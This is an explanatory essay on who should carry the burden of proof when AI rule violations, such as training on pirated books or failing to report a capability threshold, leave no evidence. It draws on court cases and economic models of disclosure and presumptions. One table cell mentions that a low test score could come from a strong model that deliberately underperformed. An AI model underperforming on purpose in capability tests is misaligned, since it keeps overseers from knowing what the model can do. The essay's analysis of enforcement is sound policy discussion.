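# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI rule violations leave no evidence

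## What a burden of proof is and how a violation can leave no evidence

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which side in a dispute must prove a fact and loses if it can't. Courts and regulators need such rules because they have to decide cases even when they cannot find out what happened. The accuser usually bears the burden. That works poorly for some rules on artificial intelligence, because a company can break them without leaving evidence that an outsider could find.

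Suppose a novelist suspects that a company (the developer) trained its language model on her book without permission. When she asked the model about a minor character, its reply included a detail from chapter nine and two sentences nearly identical to hers. She has no other evidence. The developer knows which files it used. It may have used a pirated copy of the novel, or only reviews and fan pages that quote it, which we will assume the rules allow.

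Complaints like the invented novelist's are common. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have filed three suits against the companies behind the model Grok, alleging that pirated copies of their books were used to train it. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that in an older suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the two sides had finished their written arguments by late November 2026, and the judge will rule on facts that both have accepted. Those authors are arguing about whether the use of their books was legal, but the novelist can't get that far because she can't show that anyone used hers.

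### The same facts under different rules

The term "burden of proof" is used for two different duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party who carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

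If the novelist came to court with only a hunch, she would fail to meet the burden of production and the case would end early. Her two sentences are probably enough to meet it, but the burden of persuasion is harder to meet. Suppose the judge hears everyone out and thinks the pirated copy and the fan pages are equally likely sources. The novelist loses if she carries the burden of persuasion, but wins on the same evidence if the developer carries it.

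Something like this happened to Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner of 31 years who claimed benefits for black lung disease. The administrative judge found each side's evidence equally strong, and Ondecko won because a Labor Department rule favored the claimant in such cases. The U.S. Supreme Court then struck down the rule because, under federal law, the party asking for an order bears the burden of persuasion. Ondecko therefore lost the award.

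A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convinced the decision-maker must be. The U.S. Supreme Court described three standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Ordinary suits over money require only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. Some jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence when the accusation is fraud or another wrong close to a crime. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts avoid attaching numbers to these phrases, but if the judge thought the novelist's story was 70 percent likely to be true, the novelist would win an ordinary civil suit, while a criminal prosecution on the same evidence would fail.

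The standard of proof alone decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, but conceded that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a child accused of a crime is entitled to the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

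A presumption can move a burden partway through a case. A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as true once a party shows another, unless the other side disproves the presumed fact. Ondecko benefited from one, because a miner who had the disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years did not have to prove that mining caused it. In the novelist's case, the rule might be that if a model reproduces passages from a book, the court presumes the developer trained on that book. Those passages would be her threshold showing, the limited evidence an accuser must bring before a presumption applies.

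How much this helps her depends on which burden shifts to the developer. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption shifts only the burden of production unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The novelist therefore wins the point if the developer stays silent, but she loses again if an engineer gives a credible account of the training data and the judge finds both sides equally likely to be right. A statute could also shift the burden of persuasion, and the developer would then have to show that its account is more likely true than not.

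An irrebuttable presumption goes further, because no evidence can overturn it. The black lung law also contains one of these, under which certain findings of the disease in its complicated form establish total disability even if the mine's doctors disagree. A copyright version would treat every model that reproduces two of the novelist's sentences as trained on her book, even if the developer could prove otherwise. By enacting it, the legislature would in effect change the offence from training on a book to reproducing it.

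Last, there is the adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. Say the developer wiped its download logs a week after the novelist's first letter. A judge might infer that the logs would have hurt the developer, and that could be enough to tip an even case. (How much to read into mere silence is a harder matter, and economists have built models of it.)

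### Four ways to have no evidence

People say "there is no evidence" about at least four different predicaments, and a cure for one can be useless for another.

Sometimes nobody made a record, so a court order can't produce one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an employer that never asked applicants for their race or sex may have too little data to audit, and that the city's rules bar auditors from inferring the missing data.

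Sometimes the record exists and only the suspect has it. At best, this is the novelist's position. Meta said it intentionally withheld the data mix behind its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons, one of many examples that Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) collected from litigation in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They describe a Catch-22 in which the accuser can't justify a request for access without inside information, and the company need not grant access without a justification. They also found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. TrueAllele is very different from a chatbot, but the parties seeking its code faced the same problem.

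Evidence can also be missing because someone destroyed the record. In a Canadian immigration case that Cen and colleagues discuss, a refused visa applicant wanted the spreadsheets from Chinook, a tool that laid out applicants' details for the deciding officer, but the spreadsheets were deleted daily. Such a routine can be innocent, which is part of the difficulty, because the records are missing whether a company deleted them to hide a breach or as ordinary housekeeping.

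Disclosure may not help in the remaining case, where evidence exists but looks the same whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The detail from chapter nine is an example, since it could have come from a pirated copy or a fan page. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, assuming that the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs. It concludes that even with this disclosure, an expert would face serious difficulty in proving fault or defect. But the paper is about what caused a physical injury, which is much harder to establish than whether a certain file was in a certain folder.

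All four predicaments can arise with each of three AI violations: training on forbidden data, using a model without disclosing it, and failing to report that a model has passed a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, or of training compute used as a proxy for ability, at which extra duties apply.

| | Training on forbidden data | Undisclosed model use | Unreported capability threshold |
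|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a record | The developer scraped the web and kept no list of files | An employee pasted in a chatbot's text and no system logged it | The developer never ran the test that would have revealed the ability |
| Only the suspect holds the record | The file list sits on the developer's servers | An insurer's logs show whether software or a doctor decided a claim | Test scores and compute logs stay inside the company |
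| Someone destroyed the record | The developer deleted the pirated copies after training | Chat histories expired after 30 days | The developer overwrote the saved version that scored too high |
| The evidence fits guilt and innocence alike | A quotation could come from the book or from a review | Smooth, bland prose could come from a model or a person | A low score could come from a weak model or from a strong one that underperformed |

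The insurer in the table has a real counterpart in UnitedHealth. Patients' families say the company let a program called nH Predict overrule physicians on whether to cover care, although it had promised in its policies that physicians would decide. UnitedHealth says the program was only a guide. Cen and colleagues report that the contract claims have gone ahead, but that the families still need to find out what the program did in each case.

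### Five ways to arrange the burden

Lawmakers who want to do something about missing evidence have five main arrangements open to them, and the novelist would fare differently under each.

1. The accuser proves the breach, and the court compels disclosure. This is the ordinary American civil suit. The novelist keeps the burden of persuasion but gets to look. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the looking came down to a search of the training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, a method which, as Cen and colleagues note, can miss paraphrases and copies republished elsewhere.

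2. The burden shifts after a threshold showing. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes this for models derived from other models. The copyright owner would show that a court had already condemned the earlier model and that the new one principally derives from it. The developer would then have to prove a clean lineage or a proper rebuild. The proposal would move persuasion as well as production, and it leans on a precedent in patent law, where Congress made a similar move for secret manufacturing processes. A French bill on training data also starts from a threshold showing.

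3. The burden shifts when the developer breaks a duty to keep or disclose records. Here the novelist doesn't need the detail from chapter nine. She shows that the developer had to keep a list of its sources and has none. Courts in medical malpractice cases already do something close to this, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023): they can place the burden of production on the party who "is or should be in control of the evidence". The "should be" reaches the hospital that never wrote up the chart. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive likewise backed a right to request evidence with a presumption, as *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) describes.

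4. The developer earns approval in advance. Before release it would have to satisfy a regulator that its training data was clean, and the novelist would prove nothing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists several proposals in this spirit, including "safety cases" (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system meets the regulator's standards), and gives their common reasoning: developers know more about their models than regulators do, so they should bear the risk of failing to demonstrate compliance.

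5. The missing record is itself the offence. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a hiring tool without a recent bias audit breaks the law whether or not the tool is biased. A developer with no list of sources would pay a fine on the same principle. The novelist might get nothing out of it, since nobody would have established that her book was on the list.

Compelled disclosure helps only if the developer still has a record. If the developer never made one, or deleted it, the accuser needs a rule that attaches a consequence to the missing record. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer does this, but it can harm innocent developers. To show that it did not train on the novel, a developer needs an exculpatory record, meaning a document or log that a compliant party can use to prove it complied. If no law required the developer to keep one, a new presumption could condemn it for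 being unable to prove a negative. This is an argument for announcing the record-keeping duty before shifting the burden.

### Punishing the innocent and missing the guilty

Any of these arrangements will produce mistakes. Justice Harlan's concurring opinion in *Winship* described two kinds, punishing an innocent person and clearing a guilty one. Lowering the standard of proof makes the first more common and the second less common. Harlan wrote that the choice of standard should therefore depend on how bad each mistake is.

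Let *p* be the judge's probability that the developer broke the rule, *A* the harm to society from punishing an innocent developer, and *B* the harm from clearing a guilty one. Punishing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and clearing has an expected harm of *p* × *B*, so punishing is better only when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is one half, which is the civil standard. If punishing the innocent is ten times worse, the cutoff rises to about 91 percent. If clearing the guilty is nine times worse, as someone might argue about a dangerous model that nobody reported, it drops to 10 percent.

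Suppose there are a hundred disputes like the novelist's, each with even odds that the developer is guilty. If the accusers bear the burden of persuasion, all hundred developers win, including about fifty who are guilty. If the developers bear it, all hundred lose, including about fifty who are innocent. The number of mistakes is the same either way. Better evidence could reduce that number, so a good part of the case for shifting a burden depends on whether the shift gets developers to make records and hand them over.

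Cen and Alur think the placement of the burden affects how much data an employer releases. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying what the auditor should presume at the start. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the employer benefits from releasing as little data as possible, because limited data will rarely overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the tool does not comply, the employer has a strong incentive to release more. This argument is based on incentives, and they did not test it on employers.

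Civil, criminal and regulatory cases weigh the two mistakes differently. In a private suit for money, Harlan thought a wrong verdict was about equally serious whichever side it favoured. In a criminal case, convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one, and under *Winship* the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. That leaves little room for presuming a developer guilty of a training-data crime. A legislature that wanted criminal penalties would probably do better to make failing to keep the record the offence, because a prosecutor can prove that a record is missing.

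It is harder to say which standard of proof suits regulatory cases, because the stakes range from a modest fine to a ban on a product. American agencies seeking a penalty must usually show that a breach is more likely than not. A company applying for a licence bears the burden from the start because it is the one asking for an order. *Addington* comes closest to guidance on what to do when proof is scarce. In that case, which concerned confinement in a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence. It found that the more-likely-than-not standard put too much of the risk of error on the patient. It also decided against the criminal standard, partly because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that a state might never prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. Difficulty of proof can therefore justify a lower standard even when a person's liberty is at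 stake, though the Court still left the burden on the state.

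## What economic models say about who should prove what

Economists usually ask how developers would behave if they knew in advance who would have to prove what, whereas a judge in the novelist's case looks back at what one developer did. The economists' models can't settle the question for AI on their own, because the answers depend on quantities that someone would have to measure. One quantity that recurs across the models is the chance that an innocent developer can prove its innocence.

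The starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the threat of the law then comes down to a single product:

expected penalty = probability of proof × sanction

Suppose the developer would save $10 million by using pirated books instead of buying licences. It has a financial reason to obey only if the expected penalty is more than $10 million. A fine of $20 million with a one-in-two chance of proof gives an expected penalty of exactly $10 million, and so does a fine of $1 billion with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

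Becker concluded from this that the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to let the probability of conviction fall close to zero and raise the punishment to match, since police and courts cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing. If that worked for AI rules, missing evidence would hardly matter, because the legislature could leave the whole burden of proof with the accuser and greatly increase the fine.

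### Why a larger fine cannot replace proof

One obstacle is that the developer may be unable to pay the fine. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set the ideal fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, and note that the law deters too little once this figure exceeds the offender's wealth. If a start-up has $50 million in assets and the chance of proof is one in a hundred, its expected penalty is at most $500,000, whatever fine the statute sets. That is a twentieth of the $10 million it would save. The same problem can arise with very rich companies if proof is rare enough. At one chance in ten thousand, the fine would have to be $100 billion.

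According to *Law enforcement and legal presumptions* (2001), presuming guilt may become the cost-effective rule in two situations, when penalties are capped and when the enforcement budget is limited. AI regulation seems to fit both, but a presumption of guilt faces another obstacle, discussed next.

Courts sometimes punish the innocent. Everyone can see that clearing guilty developers weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that punishing innocent ones weakens it too, because a developer compares the penalty it expects if it breaks the rule with the penalty it expects if it obeys. Let *a* be the chance that a court wrongly clears a guilty developer, and *c* the chance that it wrongly condemns an innocent one. Breaking the rule then adds this much to the developer's expected penalty:

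(1 − *a* − *c*) × probability of a case × fine

Suppose one developer in ten ends up in court and the fine is $200 million. If courts never make mistakes, breaking the rule adds $20 million to a developer's expected penalty. If they clear 60 percent of guilty defendants and fine 20 percent of innocent ones, it adds only $4 million. The legislature could restore the $20 million difference by raising the fine to $1 billion, but every innocent developer would then face an expected penalty of $20 million.

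In the hundred evenly balanced disputes described earlier, the bracket is zero whoever carries the burden of persuasion. If the accusers carry it, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, and these values swap if the developers do. No fine, however large, then deters anyone, so moving the burden achieves nothing unless something else changes too.

One way around this problem is to require a threshold showing. The formula assumes that guilty and innocent developers are equally likely to end up in court, but a good showing would bring in mostly guilty ones, and then even a court that condemned everybody would deter some breaches. The showing is only as reliable as the test behind it, though, and tests for training data produce both false positives and false negatives. The alternative is to get better evidence from developers once they are in court, which is the focus of most economic work on burdens of proof.

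### Who can prove it more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, asked which side should have to bring evidence if the court wants to keep the cost of litigation down. They were writing about what is here called the burden of production. In their model, the party with the burden presents the evidence if it is favourable and otherwise gives up, while the other party never bothers. Nobody spends anything, in other words, unless the party with the burden is in the right. It follows that the accuser should have the burden if

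chance of a breach × accuser's cost of proving it < chance of no breach × developer's cost of proving that

Hay and Spier give an example in which the accuser's costs are 50 percent higher than the defendant's and nine people in ten obey the law. The left side is 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.15, and the right side is 0.9, which is six times as large. The accuser should therefore have the burden unless the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely to follow from a breach as from compliance. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might well pass that test, but a failed operation would not, since careful surgeons' operations also fail.

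This gives a reason for the ordinary rule that accusers must produce evidence first, and for several exceptions to it. American taxpayers must usually produce the evidence when the Internal Revenue Service pursues them in tax court, because they have better access to their own finances. A borrower who says he has repaid a debt has to prove it, which is easy if he kept the receipt.

For AI, the gap in costs could be much wider than 50 percent. If the novelist's experts would need $3 million to search the training data, and the developer could produce a reliable list of files for $100,000, her costs are thirty times the developer's. Even if only one developer in ten breaks the rule, the left side is now 3 and the right side is still 0.9, so the burden belongs with the developer before anyone has looked at her two suspicious sentences. At that rate of violation, the break-even cost ratio is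 nine. A court order to disclose doesn't solve this problem, because Hay and Spier count the cost of disclosure as part of the cost of proof, and an accuser who doesn't know which files matter may rationally demand all of them and search through them.

The model makes the strong assumptions that both sides know what the evidence shows, that the evidence settles the point, and that presenting it costs little compared with the stakes. Under these conditions the guilty always lose and the innocent always win, so if the legal rule itself is sensible, who has the burden affects legal fees but not anyone's conduct. A companion article by Hay extends the model to include the decision to sue, settlement out of court, and litigants who are unsure whether a claim has merit.

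The novelist has no idea what is on the developer's servers, and there may be nothing there. Hay and Spier's result is a good argument about records the developer holds, but it doesn't help much if no record was made.

### What silence proves

Their article also includes a thought experiment about silence. Suppose a court knows that the developer has a perfect record of its training data, and the developer knows that it will lose if it keeps quiet. If it keeps quiet anyway, the court can conclude that the record is damning. This holds whether the standard of proof is 1 percent or 99 percent, because an innocent developer would have spoken up.

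The reasoning comes from the economics of selling. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the result "unravelling", and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains it in steps that are easy to apply to AI.

Suppose five developers used training text that was 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent pirated, and each can prove its own figure for free. The developer at 0 percent publishes its file list. Observers can now work out that the other four average 25 percent, so the developer at 10 percent looks worse by staying silent than by telling the truth, and it publishes too. The average for the silent developers rises to 30 percent, so the developer at 20 percent publishes. This continues, without any law requiring disclosure, until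 only the developer at 40 percent is silent and observers can infer its figure.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why companies withhold information. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any news to share, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Similarly, an innocent AI developer that never kept a list of its files has nothing to show, so outsiders can't tell it apart from a guilty developer that stays silent.

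How much cover it gives is a matter of arithmetic. Let *v* be the share of developers that broke the rule, *q* the chance that an innocent developer has an exculpatory record, and *f* the chance that a violator can fake one. A violator stays silent unless it has a fake, and an innocent developer stays silent only if it has no record. The probability that a silent developer is guilty is then

*v*(1 − *f*) / [*v*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *q*)]

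Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers broke the rule and, for now, that nobody can fake a record. If 90 percent of the 800 innocent developers have records, 720 will produce them. The other 80 will be silent, as will the 200 guilty ones, so the probability that a silent developer is guilty is 71 percent. If only 30 percent of the innocent developers have records, 560 of them will be silent, and the probability falls to 26 percent. A judge who knew only the overall violation rate would have estimated 20 percent, so silence is weak evidence of guilt in that case.

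| Innocent developers with a record (*q*) | Chance that a silent developer is guilty if nobody can fake a record (*f* = 0) | The same if half of violators can (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 15% |
| 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 87.5% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 56% |
| 99% | 96% | 93% |

If one developer in five breaks the rule, silence makes guilt more likely than not only when *q* is above 0.75. If half of the violators can fake a record, *q* has to be above 0.875. A stricter standard of proof also raises the threshold. If "clear and convincing" meant a 75 percent probability of guilt, *q* would have to exceed about 0.92 even if no violator could fake a record.

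The result also depends on *v*, which a threshold showing can raise. Suppose that violators' models are twice as likely as other models to reproduce passages from a novel, and that the presumption covers only developers whose models do so. One in three of those developers is a violator, and the *q* needed for silence to count falls from 0.75 to 0.5. But if only one developer in twenty breaks the rule and the legislature requires no threshold showing, *q* must be almost 0.95, which means that nearly every innocent developer must be able to produce its records.

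An accuser's failure to produce evidence is also informative. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to both parties. Listening to both parties works better in the model, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof to draw information out of them. If neither side produces evidence, the arbitrator should therefore lean against the side that was more likely to have it.

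To see why, suppose an innocent developer can prove its innocence nine times in ten, but the novelist can prove a real breach only three times in ten. Neither side will have proof in 70 percent of the cases where the developer is guilty and in 10 percent of those where it is innocent, so the lack of proof is quite strong evidence against the developer. If the novelist has the better access to evidence, the inference reverses. Shin's ranking of the two procedures is less secure. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) modelled the evidence differently, with each party presenting its most favourable piece, and found that neither procedure is always better. But the inference from a lack of proof doesn't depend on which procedure is better overall.

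### Records before presumptions

Now suppose a legislature enacts the presumption, so that any developer in court that can't produce a record loses. Courts will wrongly clear the violators who have fakes, which makes *a* equal to *f*. They will wrongly condemn the innocent developers who have no record, which makes *c* equal to 1 − *q*. Put these into Polinsky and Shavell's bracket and it shrinks to

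*q* − *f*

The presumption therefore deters to the extent that innocent developers are better at producing records than guilty ones are at faking them. With *q* at 0.9 and no forgery, it has 90 percent of the deterrent effect of perfect courts. With *q* at 0.3 and no forgery, it has 30 percent, and if all 1,000 developers came to court, the courts would condemn 560 innocent ones. If *q* is 0.3 and half of the violators can fake a record, the deterrent effect is negative, and a developer would reduce its risk of punishment by breaking the rule and forging a record.

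That is the economic case for imposing a duty to keep records first and a presumption afterwards. The duty won't raise *q* much unless it takes effect before training starts and specifies what to keep. Once the duty is in force, it also addresses the difficulty Dye identified, because a developer that says it never had a list of files is admitting to a different offence.

The presumption alone would lead some innocent developers to keep records for their own protection. But it can't help with models that are already trained, and it works badly on companies without much to lose. Suppose that records cost $500,000 and that an innocent developer has a 2 percent chance of facing a claim. A company that stands to lose $50 million has an expected loss of $1 million without records, so it pays for them. A start-up worth $5 million has an expected loss of only $100,000, so it doesn't keep records,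 and *q* stays low among start-ups.

A modest fine for missing records would deter the start-up. If inspectors visit half of all developers and the fine is $1.5 million, skipping the records has an expected cost of $750,000. That is more than the records cost, and the start-up could pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point with a chemical tank that has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. In principle, the state can deter the owner equally well by charging $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using a substandard tank, but the owner is much more likely to have $1 million.

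Developers pay to keep these records, and their customers bear some of the cost through higher prices. Hay and Spier's comparison leaves out this expense because it starts once a dispute exists, whereas most developers that keep records will never face a claim. If a thousand developers each spent $500,000, the total would be $500 million. If their records saved accusers $3 million in each of fifty lawsuits, the saving would be $150 million. On those figures, the duty would be worthwhile only if it also prevented breaches that would have caused at least $350 million in harm. The duty would cost much less if developers log their downloads anyway, as some may, and only have to keep the logs.

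Presuming that a silent developer is guilty will be wrong about small firms more often than the average suggests. Suppose that 95 percent of large innocent developers have good records but only half of small ones do, and that one in five developers in each group breaks the rule. A large developer that stays silent is then 83 percent likely to be guilty, but a small one is only 33 percent likely to be, so the presumption would usually be wrong about small developers.

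Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that when the parties in a criminal case run their own investigations, their wealth limits what they can spend, which can produce large inequalities. A state-run inquiry may then be better, although the adversarial system delivers any given level of justice at a lower social cost. This is an argument for having the regulator examine small AI developers' files itself, or at least accept simpler records from them.

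Forgery can undo much of the benefit. A detailed record-keeping rule raises *q*, but it also gives violators a template, so it may raise *f* as well. One partial remedy is for the developer to lodge a digital fingerprint of its file list with an outsider on the day that training begins. It couldn't then alter the list later without someone noticing. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal files that the developer had left off the list in the first place, though, so spot checks against the actual data would still be necessary. (Deleting an honest record is a different trick, and courts have their own rules for it.)

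*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) models civil cases in which evidence about a party's care is imperfect and the parties may distort it. The ordinary more-likely-than-not standard can still produce efficient behaviour in this model if courts also apply the common law's rules for excluding evidence. It can also produce inefficient behaviour, depending on what everyone expects others to do. Telling courts in advance who has the burden of proof is useful because it helps to settle those expectations.

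Heavier penalties for hiding information could reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller disclosed less often when the damages went up or when getting caught became more likely. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, while a seller whose news is only slightly bad would owe them very little. Damages paid to an AI developer's own customers might have the same effect, but a fine paid to the state shouldn't, because nobody would pay a silent developer more on account of it.

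### Lawful work that a presumption discourages

So far the innocent developer has only had to decide whether to keep records, but it could also decide not to build the model. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this possibility should be central to any decision about how much evidence to require. (Kaplow is concerned more with the standard of proof than with who carries the burden, but a presumption has a similar effect because it lets an accuser win with less evidence.) When a court accepts weaker evidence, the expected penalty rises both for people who do harm and for people whose conduct only looks similar. This deters some of the first group, but it also leads some of the second group to stop, which Kaplow calls chilling.

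Suppose a weaker evidence requirement would prevent ten breaches, each with a net cost to society of $5 million, but would also end forty lawful projects worth $800,000 each. The benefit is $50 million and the loss is $32 million, so the change is worth making. If it ended eighty projects, the loss would be $64 million and the change would be a mistake. This calculation doesn't use the probability that any particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow criticizes the traditional standards because they are based on that probability.

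On this view, courts should accept weak evidence when the harm is extreme, the threat of a penalty would readily deter it, and there is little lawful activity that the penalty might also discourage. They should require very strong evidence when the harm is small, most offenders would not be deterred, and a lot of lawful activity is at risk. Failing to report a dangerous model may be closer to the first case. Training data violations seem closer to the second, because a nervous developer could throw out every lawful review and fan page to make sure its model never quotes a novel.

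One of Kaplow's counterintuitive results is that requiring stronger evidence can increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. People become less afraid to engage in the lawful activity, so more of them do, and more end up in court by mistake. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* also shows that the best burden of proof depends on whether officials stand watch for violations, investigate after they see harm, or audit people at random. Training on forbidden data often does no harm that an official would notice, so random audits are probably the closest fit.

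Kaplow treats approval in advance differently, comparing it to a medical decision in which the doctor weighs how much good a treatment might do against how much damage. A regulator may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of the patients who take it, if it helps them dramatically and the side effects are mild. A regulator licensing an AI model would face a similar choice. It would be strange to refuse a very useful model because of a 51 percent chance of a trivial breach, or to approve one with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

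*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) models how presumptions affect both how careful people are and whether they sue. A presumption in this model determines how heavily the court weighs each side's evidence. A strong presumption in favour of defendants ends lawsuits but makes people careless, while a strong one in favour of plaintiffs makes people careful but encourages lawsuits. Part of the reason for these lawsuits, which Hay and Spier had already noticed, is that a defendant with the burden will pay something to avoid the expense of proving its innocence, so even a plaintiff with a bad claim may sue. A moderate presumption results in some carelessness and some litigation.

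According to Bernardo and colleagues, the best presumption depends on how much society values the effort, what it costs to file a suit, and how much more easily a diligent party can defend itself than a careless one. The last factor is close to the gap between *q* and *f*, and it is reassuring that a quite different model reaches the same conclusion.

Not every economic model favours putting the burden of proof on the developer. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, also judged the burden by its effect on conduct outside the courtroom, and concluded that the incentive is strongest when the burden falls on the party whose conduct is not in question, which here is the novelist. However, the model concerns a contest over evidence, and the novelist may have no evidence. Sanchirico's argument for leaving the burden with her has some force if courts can give her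 access to the developer's files. But if the files don't exist, the developer has little to fear when she bears the burden.

Kaplow says that sensible recommendations would need context-specific evidence that is not readily available. The values of *v*, *q* and *f* used above are invented, and different ones would reverse some of the conclusions. Violations and forgeries are hard to count because the people responsible hide them. *q* is probably the easiest of the three to measure. A regulator could pick fifty developers that nobody has accused of anything, ask each for a list of the files behind its latest model, and count how many can produce one.

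## How courts treat a party that holds, hides or destroys the proof

A judge in the novelist's case must decide what to conclude from one developer's missing files, and can't survey fifty developers to find out how often innocent ones keep records. Courts have faced this problem for at least three centuries. Their rules range from letting a jury assume that hidden evidence would have hurt the party that hid it to making the accused prove its innocence even if it hid nothing.

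### Withheld and destroyed evidence

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a Court of King's Bench case, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and removed the stones. When the boy refused the goldsmith's offer of three halfpence, the apprentice handed back the empty socket. The boy sued, but he could not produce the stones to prove their value. Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* recounts that the Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the best quality, they should "presume the strongest against him". The jury awarded the boy the price of the best jewels.

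The presumption in *Armory v Delamirie* settled only the value of the boy's stones, because he had already proved that the shop took them. The ruling was therefore narrower than the maxim lawyers connect with it, that courts presume everything against a person who destroys or withholds evidence. Jewellers' testimony about the finest stone that would fit the socket also limited the value the court could presume. If the novelist had proved that the developer downloaded a library of pirated books, and the developer refused to list the titles, a court could reasonably presume that hers was among them. *Armory* would help her much less to prove that the developer had downloaded anything.

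The goldsmith could have answered the presumption by producing the stones, but a party that has destroyed its records can't produce them. For lost electronic records, American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in December 2015. Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains it clause by clause. The rule applies only if a party lost data it should have kept because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable, the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. A developer that wiped its download logs a week after the novelist's first letter almost certainly had a duty to keep them. It may have had none if it wiped them a year before she wrote, although she could argue that with so many authors suing, any developer should have expected a claim.

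When the loss has damaged the other side's case, the judge may order only measures that repair the damage. These can still be serious, and Joseph's examples include treating a fact as established and barring a party from presenting evidence on a point. The judge may take the most severe measures only after also finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data. These measures are presuming that the logs were unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, and ending the case in the novelist's favour.

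Before 2015, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through carelessness. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, defends the change to requiring intent. People infer that destroyed records were damaging because they assume the party destroyed them for that reason, which isn't true of a careless party. If an automatic clean-up deletes the logs of 30 percent of guilty developers and 30 percent of innocent ones, a judge who discovers that a developer's logs are gone learns nothing about that developer's guilt.

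Since few people admit to this intent, courts look at when and how the party deleted the data, what it kept, and whether it has a believable explanation. Allman describes a case between two headset makers, *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, in which an executive had deleted emails and urged others to do the same. The judge found intent. In a case against the drug company Actelion, another judge thought it "just as likely" that someone had approved a deletion through inattention, and did not find intent. The novelist, who can't prove what the logs contained, would have to prove the intent of whoever deleted them, and she would again lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

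Proving that a party destroyed evidence on purpose may not be enough to win the case. In the antitrust litigation over Google's app store, the judge told the jury it could hold the loss of Google's chat messages against the company, but refused to end the case over their loss.

The intent requirement covers only electronic data, which produces odd results. Joseph contrasts it with *Silvestri v. General Motors*, in which a man suing over a defective car had failed to preserve it, perhaps only through negligence. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claim because General Motors could no longer examine the car and defend itself. A saved version of an AI model is like that car in that experts would need to test it. But a model is electronic data, so if the developer carelessly overwrites it, the judge can't presume that the tests would have gone badly for the developer.

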